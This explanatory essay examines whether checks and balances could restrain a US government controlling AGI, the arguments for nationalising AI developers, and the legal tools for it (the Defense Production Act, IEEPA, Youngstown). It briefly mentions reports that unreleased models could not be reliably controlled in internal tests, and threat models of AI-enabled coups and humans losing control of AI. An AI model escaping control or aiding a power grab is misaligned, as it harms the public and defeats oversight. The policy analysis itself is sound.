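# Checks and Balances, Nationalisation and the Control of Advanced AI

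## What would it mean for a government to control AGI, and what are checks and balances?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A government or company that controlled AGI could use it for work that now takes thousands of people, from drafting laws to planning military operations. This bears on the old political problem of how to restrain whoever holds the most power in a country. Democracies rely on checks and balances, which are arrangements that let one part of a state or society block, expose or punish abuse of power by another. People disagree about whether these arrangements would still work against a government with AGI, and about whether governments should take over AGI development from private developers.

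A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable AI models of its time. At the end of 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading companies also hold stronger unreleased models, which the news site Axios described in November 2026, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. *'Stop training new models'*, Business Today's summary of the Axios story, called the unreleased models far more capable than the public ones and added that researchers had found no reliable way to control their behaviour in internal tests. Axios also reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for over a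 century.

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Whoever holds the weights and enough computers can run the model, in as many copies as the computers allow. Control of AGI therefore depends on who holds the weights and the computers, who decides what to train, and who decides what the finished model may do and for whom.

### Degrees of state control

Nationalisation ordinarily means transferring ownership and control of a company or industry to the state. Writers on AI policy call this total nationalisation to distinguish it from soft nationalisation, in which the state gains increasing control over private developers through contracts, orders, shares, vetoes or access rights, without full ownership. The term soft nationalisation reflects a forecast that the United States government will add more of these instruments as its security worries grow, and will take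 companies over outright only as a last resort. The instruments range roughly from weak to strong.

| Degree of control | What the government gains | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | A chance to test a model before the public gets it | Whether and when to release the model |
| Licensing | The power to forbid training or release | What to build and submit for approval |
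| Procurement conditions | A say over the models it buys | Whether to sell on those terms |
| Minority shares | Part of the profits, sometimes votes or a veto | Most things, through managers and other shareholders |
| Compulsory orders | The power to command or forbid a particular act | Whatever the order leaves alone, and whether to sue |
| A single state-directed project | The choice of who trains the most capable models, and for what | How to do the work, as a contractor |
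| Full ownership | The weights, the computers and every decision about them | Nothing |

The order is only approximate. A five per cent non-voting stake gives a government less control than the power to withhold a licence, and a large customer can often put more pressure on a company than a small shareholder can.

The US government already routinely gets early access to AI models. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024, so all five major American developers now give it their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The new agreements cover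 versions with safeguards reduced or switched off, according to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*, because testers want to know what the models can do without them.

President Trump extended the practice on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Under its voluntary framework, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency, draw up a classified benchmark that determines which models qualify. The order creates no licence and no duty to seek clearance, as Tom's Hardware stressed in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, so developers can decline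 to take part.

The US government has set conditions on the AI it buys since at least July 2025, when Trump barred federal agencies from procuring AI systems that slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas". Engadget described this as an ideological test for companies. Such a condition formally applies only to government purchases, but a developer that trains one model for all its customers may find it simplest to meet the condition for all of them.

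The clearest compulsory order so far came on 12 June, ten days after Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening section. In a private letter, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere, used its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, after the company had pledged to address security risks and to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models. The Bloomberg reporters Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, called the order the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations up to then, and noted doubts about whether export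 controls can lawfully regulate access to a model. The policy writer Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks the worry was domestic cybersecurity and that officials chose export controls because they had no more precise tool available at short notice.

In the same weeks, OpenAI initially limited access to its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners the administration had approved. It did so at the government's request, without any published order. Companies are presumably more likely to comply with such requests once a government has shown what it can do to a company that displeases it.

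The forms of control at the top of the scale do not yet exist in the United States. In a centralised project, only one organisation would be allowed to train the most capable models in a country or alliance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has forecast a project like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Such a project could turn AI companies into contractors and leave their shareholders in place, whereas under full ownership the government would buy out the shareholders or expropriate them. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path.

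Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, says nationalisation has already begun, if the word covers equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and security vetoes. Kalash points to the American government's stake in the chipmaker Intel and its reported talks about one in OpenAI, and sees the same trend abroad: India backs domestic developers with public computing power, the European Union raises capital for AI data centres, the Gulf states invest through sovereign wealth funds, and China treats AI infrastructure as an industrial and geopolitical project.

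This seems to stretch the word "nationalisation" too far. Governments inspect and license banks and drug makers, but few people would call those companies nationalised. A more useful test is who has the final say when the company and the government disagree. Under early access, the company does. For eighteen days in June 2026, the Commerce Department had the final say, at least over foreign users of two models.

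Kalash is right, though, that control can move to the state without a single public decision. A bill to buy Anthropic, which investors then valued at $965 billion, would have forced a debate and a vote in Congress, while the letter of 12 June required neither. The White House completed its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Legislators and journalists find it hard to check an arrangement whose terms they cannot read.

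### Checks and balances

The executive branch of government, led by a president or prime minister, carries out the law and commands the armed forces. The legislature makes the law, and the courts apply it to disputes. The best-known argument for separating these powers appears in a series of essays that James Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote in 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution.

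In *Federalist 47, Federalist 48, and Federalist 51*, Madison defines tyranny as "the accumulation of all powers, legislative, executive, and judiciary, in the same hands," whether those hands belong to one person or many, and whether or not anyone elected them. Following the French philosopher Montesquieu, he held that freedom ends when whoever has the whole power of one branch also has the whole power of another. He accepted some overlap between the branches, which is necessary because a branch with no say in what the others do cannot stop them.

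Madison then asked what would keep the branches apart in practice. He thought that writing the boundaries into a constitution was not enough, because the American states had shown him how easily a determined legislature crossed these "parchment barriers". He proposed giving the holders of each office both the legal means to resist the other branches and a personal reason to do so. Judges keep their posts permanently, so they soon stop depending on whoever appointed them. Neither judges nor the president should depend on the legislature for their pay. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", meaning that people who want to protect the standing of their own office will also protect the constitution, even if they are no more virtuous than anyone else.

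Madison considered elections the main control on government and called other controls "auxiliary precautions". In *The Federalist 51* he added another, the division of power between the national government and the states. He called this a double security, since the two levels of government check each other while each also divides power internally.

Madison thought the legislature was the most dangerous branch in a republic and the executive was weak enough to need strengthening. That part of his argument is dated, since people who worry about AGI in government mostly fear a powerful executive and a weak legislature. Leicht, writing about the Fable 5 episode, describes a president who claims supreme power over the executive branch and a paralysed Congress.

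Sunstein's *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* (2025) distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse: separation of powers, which forbids one branch to do another's work, and checks and balances, which give each branch some power over the others, as when the Senate tries an official whom the House of Representatives has impeached. Sunstein also explains how dividing power protects citizens. Congress can make something a crime, but the executive decides separately whether to prosecute, so the state cannot punish anyone for it unless two institutions with different incentives agree. He notes that this argument rests on judgments about how institutions are likely to behave, which could be wrong. If the executive is corrupt or serves private interests, its freedom not to act protects the wrong people. The same caution applies to AGI, because a check that worked when governments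 needed large staffs may work differently when they no longer need them.

The checks that matter for AGI fall into three groups.

A legislature can check the executive by refusing money, demanding documents and testimony, rewriting the law and, in the American system, removing the president. Courts can declare a government action unlawful and order it to stop. These formal powers are strong, but they are slow and depend on the executive obeying. They also vary from country to country. In Britain, the prime minister normally leads the majority in the House of Commons, so the legislature restrains the executive partly through rebellion within the governing party. In China, the Communist Party directs the legislature, the courts and the government, and neither the legislature nor the courts can overrule the Party's leadership.

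**Inside the executive.** Civil servants carry out policy and can object, delay, refuse or resign. Inspectors general audit and investigate the agencies in which they work. Military officers swear loyalty to the Constitution and have a duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders. Madison also wanted lower offices arranged so that each could check another. But many of these people answer to the leader they are supposed to restrain. CAISI, which currently tests companies' models, is a small example. It has no permanent basis in law, and Tom's Hardware reported that a new director, Collin Burns, lost the post after four days amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. If the government built the models itself, CAISI's staff would be judging their own superiors' work.

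Some checks come from outside the national government. Voters can remove a government, and the press can report reasons to do so. American states, like provinces in other federations, have their own legislatures and courts. Private companies can also act as a check by refusing a contract, publishing what officials have demanded of them, or suing the government, as Anthropic did after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk in March 2026.

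### Two questions

Whether checks and balances can bind a government that controls AGI depends on their institutional robustness, meaning their ability to keep working when a powerful actor tries to override them. The danger is power concentration, a shift of effective control over political, military or economic decisions to very few people. At the extreme, this could be an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes power by relying on AI in place of human supporters. In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office lawfully seizes unlawful powers. None of this requires nationalisation, because a government could buy AGI from a private supplier, as it buys aircraft, and still misuse it.

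Nationalisation could strengthen or weaken the checks on government. It would remove one check outside the state by turning a company that can say no to the government into part of the government. It would also subject AGI development to legislative budgets, inspectors general and the constitutional rules that bind officials but mostly do not bind companies. The overall result depends largely on which of these effects is stronger in practice. This is a separate question from whether the checks would hold. Someone could believe that American institutions would survive a president with AGI and still oppose nationalisation as a needless risk, or expect them to fail and still support it because private control would be worse.

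That last view has some merit, because a company leader who controlled AGI would raise the same problem as a president who did. Madison's definition of tyranny covers rulers who appoint themselves. Leicht considers a future in which frontier systems threaten the state's monopoly on violence and their owners become as powerful as any nation. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) objects to leaving such a technology "in the hands of oligarchs". Directors and shareholders can dismiss some company leaders, rivals can overtake them, and regulators and courts can punish them. But nobody outside the company votes for them, and the most powerful of these restraints, the state, works only while it remains stronger than the company.

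## Why do some people want AGI development nationalised?

Some people want AGI development nationalised because they fear that company leaders could come to rival the state. Others worry about foreign spies, hope that a single developer would be easier to stop, or believe that governments will take control whatever anyone else wants. The people who hold these views have little else in common. They include a former OpenAI researcher, writers for socialist magazines and the heads of some technology companies. They want different things from a government project, and most of their arguments depend on an assumption about the government that would run it.

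### Security

Aschenbrenner made the security argument in *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, so rival states would try to steal the model weights and the research behind them. Start-ups cannot keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, and Aschenbrenner did not think anyone should trust them with such a weapon anyway. He concluded that the government had to run the project to build superintelligence.

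In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence. He predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, with the decisive work done in a sealed facility for classified material. According to *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, published by Faster, Please!, he envisaged a voluntary, government-organised consortium of AI developers and cloud companies. He did not expect the government to seize the companies outright.

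Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) listed this forecast among his main claims. The 24 months ended in June 2026. It is hard to say whether he was right, because victims of successful espionage often do not know about it.

The idea soon gained official support. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot bind it, recommended that Congress set up and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Commission proposed multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so the companies would have stayed privately owned.

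*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues on more practical grounds that developers cannot add security at the last minute, because secure infrastructure takes years to build and chips cannot be redesigned quickly. Companies struggle to justify the expense now because markets do not yet price in the military importance of superintelligence. The paper also describes AI developers as unable, for cultural and economic reasons, to adopt the security habits the technology requires.

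Some opponents of a national project accept this diagnosis. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote that companies protected their algorithmic secrets poorly, and possibly their model weights too. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit concerned mainly with the risk of humans losing control of AI.

But the government could improve security at private companies without owning or directing them. It could pay for secure data centres, vet staff and make strict security a condition of its contracts, as it does with the makers of fighter aircraft. These measures might not be enough if *America's Superintelligence Project* is right about company culture, but a government project that hired the same researchers would then face some of the same problem.

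Central control also creates a new target for spies. Security Boulevard's *Senator Sanders Wants to Own AI Companies* (2026) objects that if one public body had privileged access to all the AI companies, foreign spies would no longer need to break into each one separately. The article is criticising a plan for a public shareholding fund whose officials would sit on company boards. The objection is weaker against a closed facility with few staff, which is what Aschenbrenner had in mind.

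The argument assumes that the government is good at keeping secrets and that the main danger lies abroad. If the government itself might misuse AGI, secrecy becomes a problem, because a facility that keeps out Chinese spies will also keep out reporters and most members of Congress.

### Legitimacy

The second argument for government control of AGI is about who has the right to hold such power. Whoever controls AGI will make decisions that affect everyone's work, freedom and safety, so the public should be able to choose and remove them. Voters can remove a government, but not the founders of AI companies.

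Ackerman argued along these lines from the left in a 30 October 2026 column, where he described AI as a weapon of mass destruction. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he replied that the owners should get nothing, unlike the shareholders France paid heavily when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. He called the matter "a sovereignty question". He wants the government to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence.

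Much of Ackerman's case concerns the character of the companies. He attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause about $1 billion of damage. He also cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and kept working there. Ackerman observes that outsiders cannot see into the companies, so they cannot tell whether the staff are building something that could cause extinction or exaggerating to attract investors.

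I think this last point would be the best of them if nationalisation let the public see more. But a public company has to publish accounts and answer lawsuits, while a classified weapons programme may do neither.

Other writers on the left argue that the public has a property claim to AI. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that the public should own AI because companies built it from the collective work of humanity. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) gives the libertarian reply that every inventor draws on earlier work and that "influence does not create ownership". The property claim is mostly about who should share the profits, and a government could collect a share without deciding how anyone uses the models.

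In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders focus more on what the models are for. They point out that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic promised to develop AI in humanity's interest, and argue that market incentives came to drive the companies instead. They think developers could align models with democratic values under public ownership. In reply, Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) doubts that a change of owner would do this, since employers would still want AI to make labour cheaper.

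Opinion polls give the legitimacy argument some support. Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). When the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49 per cent thought the government should generally have the final say, 15 per cent preferred the companies and 35 per cent were unsure. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to move half of the companies' stock into a public fund won 64 per cent support, and 69 per cent among respondents who saw the question without his name. Verasight (2026) reported that 48 per cent of Republicans supported the proposal even when Sanders was named.

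None of those questions mentioned nationalisation. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports a poll that came closer, by asking Democratic voters about public ownership and operation of several industries. Far more of them supported it for AI than opposed it, though healthcare and the electricity grid were more popular choices. The poll didn't measure support among Republicans or independents.

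People can also want the government to have the final say without trusting it. Six days after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a particular model was safe. Only 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic, while the rest said they did not know enough about the situation. About two thirds felt some or a great deal of anxiety about what AI would mean for government and political decision-making.

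On 5 June 2026, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned that a "central government AI" could rewrite history, conduct mass surveillance of Americans and make benefits depend on approved behaviour (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Sacks expected conservatives to be the victims. People on the left could fear the same for themselves, since a confiscation in 2026 would have given the models to the Trump administration.

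The legitimacy argument therefore works only if the government remains accountable once it has AGI. Voters must be able to find out what officials do with the models, and a government that loses an election must leave office. Madison thought elections alone were not enough. If a single executive agency held the weights, the public would have elected the president who controlled them but might have no way to restrain that president until the next election. The argument's premises also support a weaker policy than nationalisation, because an elected legislature can regulate a company without owning it.

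### Restraint

Some people who fear that AI will escape human control see government ownership as a way to slow its development. They reason that developers may have to stop work at short notice if a system turns out to be dangerous. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so stopping several companies takes either an agreement or force, while a single project can be stopped with one decision. If nationalisation reduces the number of developers, it should make a halt easier and leave fewer chances for somebody to release a dangerous model through carelessness or malice.

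Barnett and Scher discuss this advantage in a scenario they call the US National Project, in which the US government takes increasingly direct control of AI development, perhaps by merging the leading developers or backing one of them. The government then races to build systems far more capable than human experts, hoping to gain a military lead large enough to control AI development elsewhere. Barnett and Scher think centralisation might make it simpler to decide later to slow or halt American development. If the strategy came to seem too dangerous, the project could also switch to building the technology needed to enforce a halt.

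They still consider the project too dangerous to recommend. They compare it with a "Light-Touch" future, which resembles the present, and with an internationally coordinated halt, which they prefer. Their ratings are judgements and are not based on measurements.

| Risk | US National Project | Light-Touch | Coordinated halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control of AI | High | High | Low |
| Terrorists or other malicious groups misuse AI | Low | High | Low |
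| War between great powers | High | Mid | Low |
| Lasting harmful rule, such as a global dictatorship | High | Mid | Mid |

On these ratings, moving from the present arrangement to a national project would greatly reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would make war and lasting dictatorship more likely. It would not change the risk of losing control, the risk that most worries people who make the restraint argument.

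A single developer is easier to stop only if the person in charge wants to stop it. A government that founded a project to beat China would have strong reasons to continue, and Barnett and Scher expect the race to leave little time for caution and to make problems harder to notice. Supporters of nationalisation can answer that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons despite their rivalry. That is a fair precedent for cooperation between enemies, though copying model weights is far easier than enriching uranium.

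Barnett and Scher also list ways the governance of such a project could fail. Somebody could use the AI to seize power, or fear of such abuses could stop the government from using its AI at all, which would defeat the project's purpose. These risks could divide supporters of nationalisation. Someone who wants the project to win a race may see strong checks as an obstacle, while someone who wants it to be easy to stop should want as many people as possible to be able to stop it.

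The argument assumes that the government is more cautious than the companies. The American record in 2026 is mixed, since the administration rejected burdensome regulation and then sent its letter to Anthropic ten days later. That episode suggests that officials can act quickly when something frightens them, and can do so without owning a company. However, the letter restricted the use of finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

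### Inevitability

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction that superintelligence will not come from an ordinary start-up, whether or not people want that. He reasons that AGI will be essential to military competition, that states do not leave such technologies in private hands, and that governments can compel companies within their borders. He concludes that some form of government control will come, and that people can influence only its timing and terms.

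Several industry leaders seemed in 2026 to half believe this. Around 1 March, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Sam Altman said that a government AGI project "might be better". Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* treated his remark as a sign of worry. The journalist Casey Newton, quoted in Futurism, thought Altman did not want the government to take over the companies, at least for now. Altman has been more willing to offer the government a share. He first suggested a public stake to Trump in early 2025, according to a report that Ma cites.

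Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells software to the American military and intelligence agencies. At an investors' summit in March, he said that technology companies would bring nationalisation on themselves if they threatened everyone's white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. Elon Musk called this a "good point". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the first week of June, Karp said he had been telling other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". By September he had a more cynical explanation. *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (Il Foglio, 2026) reports that he told CNBC that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted government involvement to escape legal liability, for instance over copyright, and to secure their finances.

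Sacks also blamed the companies, although he opposes nationalisation. In the statement of 5 June he said Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had destroyed public trust by predicting huge job losses. He said he could "almost support" Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax" on them. Later that day Trump told reporters the government might take shares in AI companies, which would make the public "a partnership in this revolution".

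These remarks show that nationalisation had become a respectable topic, but they are weak evidence that it will happen. Karp wants technology companies to work more closely with the military, and a warning about nationalisation helps him persuade them. Altman's company could benefit from public money.

The prediction has also fared poorly so far. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay's forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, unlike most of the political ones. The companies had not merged voluntarily, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some deadlines fall in 2027 or later.

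History also only partly supports the case for nationalisation. The US government took control of nuclear weapons and greatly slowed their spread, but it had only moderate success with missile technology and failed to keep control of cryptography. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a forum post with readers' comments, includes the objection that most military technologies do not resemble the atomic bomb. To keep AGI from China, the government would need to find a step in developing it that China could not easily repeat. That step is more likely to involve advanced chips and enormous data centres than clever software, which small teams can reproduce cheaply. But a government can restrict chip exports without taking over the companies that train models.

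The case for partial state control is easier to defend than the case for full nationalisation. Kalash considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies, but thinks no serious state wants its economy, defence and public services to depend entirely on private or foreign AI. That gives governments a reason to seek some control. Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 companies. Reason complains that the right justifies such stakes on grounds of national security and the left on grounds of democracy, and that the government gains the same powers either way.

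Kalash adds that companies may welcome a small public stake because it gives them political cover. If so, the state and the companies could grow closer without either clearly controlling the other, which is the "corporate-government fusion" that Sacks fears.

Even if government control is inevitable, it may still be bad. Expecting it is a reason to settle the terms early, while legislators and judges can still influence them, because a government that takes over in an emergency is unlikely to design limits on itself. But the prediction doesn't justify hastening the takeover, and officials who often hear that control is inevitable may become more willing to seize it. Unlike the other three arguments, this one assumes only that the government is strong, so it applies equally to a government that voters cannot remove.

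## By what legal means could the US government take control of an AI company, and what could stop it?

An American president can make AI companies serve the government ahead of other customers, restrict their dealings with foreigners and refuse to buy from them. No law clearly lets a president take over an AI company. Congress would have to authorise the seizure and pay for it. Most of the legal dispute is about how far a president could go without Congress by stretching older laws written for steel and copper.

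### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, saying that a stoppage would be a national catastrophe. The owners sued, arguing that the order amounted to lawmaking, which is the job of Congress. About eight weeks after the order, the Supreme Court ruled for the owners in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote the Court's opinion, five other justices agreed with the result, and three dissented.

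Black held that a president's power to act must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself, and that Truman had neither. Two statutes allowed the government to seize property, but Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met their conditions. They relied partly on his role as commander-in-chief. Black replied that seizing property to keep labour disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities" (reprinted in the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*).

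Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with Black's result but reasoned differently. Jackson's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952) measures a president's power by what Congress has done:

- If Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its maximum. It includes the president's own powers and everything that Congress can delegate.
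- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president has only his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the two branches may share authority or nobody is sure which of them has it.
- If the action goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb". He has his own powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the matter.

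Jackson thought Truman's seizure of the steel mills went against the will of Congress, because Truman had not followed the laws Congress had passed on when the government could seize property. He also warned that inertia or indifference in Congress may "enable, if not invite" a president to act alone (*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Teaching American History). That warning could apply to AI, on which Congress has passed very little law.

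### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) gives presidents their widest power to command companies. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes the Act's contested uses from its routine one, the priority order, which puts the government at the front of the queue for a product that a company already sells. Agencies regularly issue such orders, including for software, and their power to do so is well established.

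Under the DPA, the president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence needs. During the Korean War the government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. As written, the law could let a president assign a developer's computers to government work. But presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

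The president must first find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Presidents have interpreted "national defence" broadly under other parts of the act. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that in October 2026 the administration said it would spend $150 million under the DPA to raise petrol and diesel production, while drivers were complaining about prices. But that was a subsidy, and courts may be stricter about compulsion.

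Lawyers disagree about whether the government can compel a company to supply something it does not already make. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, think it can. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, who thinks Congress would have had to say so clearly and did not. The regulations also let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

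For an AI model, the answer depends on what counts as a new product. Suppose the Pentagon wants Claude without the contract terms that forbid using it for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government would argue that the weights stay the same and only the terms of sale change. Anthropic would argue that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, so this would be a new product. Rozenshtein thinks the sweeping language on allocation arguably favours the government.

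An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing such work would be harder to defend, because the retrained model would not exist until Anthropic made it. The government could still point to the act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. But the FBI was relying on a law that only fills gaps in court procedure, whereas the DPA expressly grants a power to compel, so the government would start from a stronger position. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech if courts treated a developer's training choices as a form of editing, but the Supreme Court has not settled whether they should.

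A company that received such an order would probably obey under protest, because disobeying it is a crime, and ask a court to suspend the order within days. Rozenshtein points out that the government may not need to win, because a credible threat can make a company give in.

Congress can block the use of the DPA by letting it expire. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. President Trump signed a stopgap funding law in early September 2026, GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. The law's text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, extends the DPA only to 11 December. A House bill, which the responsible committee approved by 41 votes to none in April, would renew the act for five years but allow compulsory orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Presidents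 declare national emergencies themselves, so this condition would limit them less than it appears to.

Even on its broadest reading, the DPA does not give the government ownership of anything it commands. As passed in 1950, the act included a power to requisition property, one of two statutory seizure powers whose terms Truman's lawyers admitted he had not followed. Congress let that power expire in 1953 and formally repealed it in 2009. A president today therefore has less statutory power to seize property than Truman had when the Supreme Court ruled against him. Older mobilisation laws, including a section of the Selective Service Act, still let the government take over a plant that refuses a military order. Congress wrote them for factories and mines, so a government that used them against an AI developer would have to persuade a court that a model is the kind of article they cover.

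### Emergency powers over foreign property

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. A president who declares a national emergency over a foreign threat may use it to block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A president could use IEEPA to forbid an AI developer from selling to Chinese customers or to freeze a foreign investor's shares in the company.

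Government lawyers might go further and argue that a few foreign shareholders give foreigners an "interest" in everything the company owns. This would be a large claim, because IEEPA lets the president "direct and compel" the use of property in which foreigners have an interest. But the act has a separate provision for confiscation, which applies only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked. That provision, which OpenJurist reproduces, covers only property that belongs to foreigners, so it would not allow the government to confiscate an American company's weights.

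From February 2025, Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every trading partner, which no president had done before. The Supreme Court rejected this use in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), holding on 20 February by six votes to three that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The majority noted that when Congress means to grant tariff powers, it does so explicitly and with limits.

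Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress for actions of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein thinks this doctrine counts against a broad reading of the DPA. He may be giving it too much weight, because only two other justices joined that part of Roberts's opinion. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that three more reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. The three dissenters thought that Congress had authorised the tariffs.

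A president who claimed that either act allowed a takeover of AI companies would still face the objection that defeated the tariffs: no president had found such a power there before, and Congress grants such powers explicitly. But the ruling left sanctions and freezes alone. It also took about a year, and the tariffs stayed in force during that time because the lower courts paused their own decisions. An AI developer that lost control of its weights for a year could win its case and still gain little.

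IEEPA is also only one of the laws on foreign dealings. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied on export controls, which have their own statutes, and the tariff ruling does not decide what those statutes allow.

### Buying shares

The government has recently acquired stakes in companies with their consent. In August 2025 it took 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* traces the purchase to the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. In return for shares, the Commerce Department gave Intel its grant money sooner and released it from most of its obligations under the grant. The CHIPS Act neither authorises nor forbids this. Lawfare concludes that the deal probably complied with the letter of the law but not its spirit, since the money was meant to produce factories.

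The government has acquired other stakes under different laws. A Japanese company needed government approval to buy U.S. Steel, and in return the administration required a "golden share" that gives the government a say in decisions such as moving jobs. The government can attach such conditions only when a foreign buyer is involved. The Pentagon's 15 per cent stake in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, probably relies on a part of the DPA that funds industrial production.

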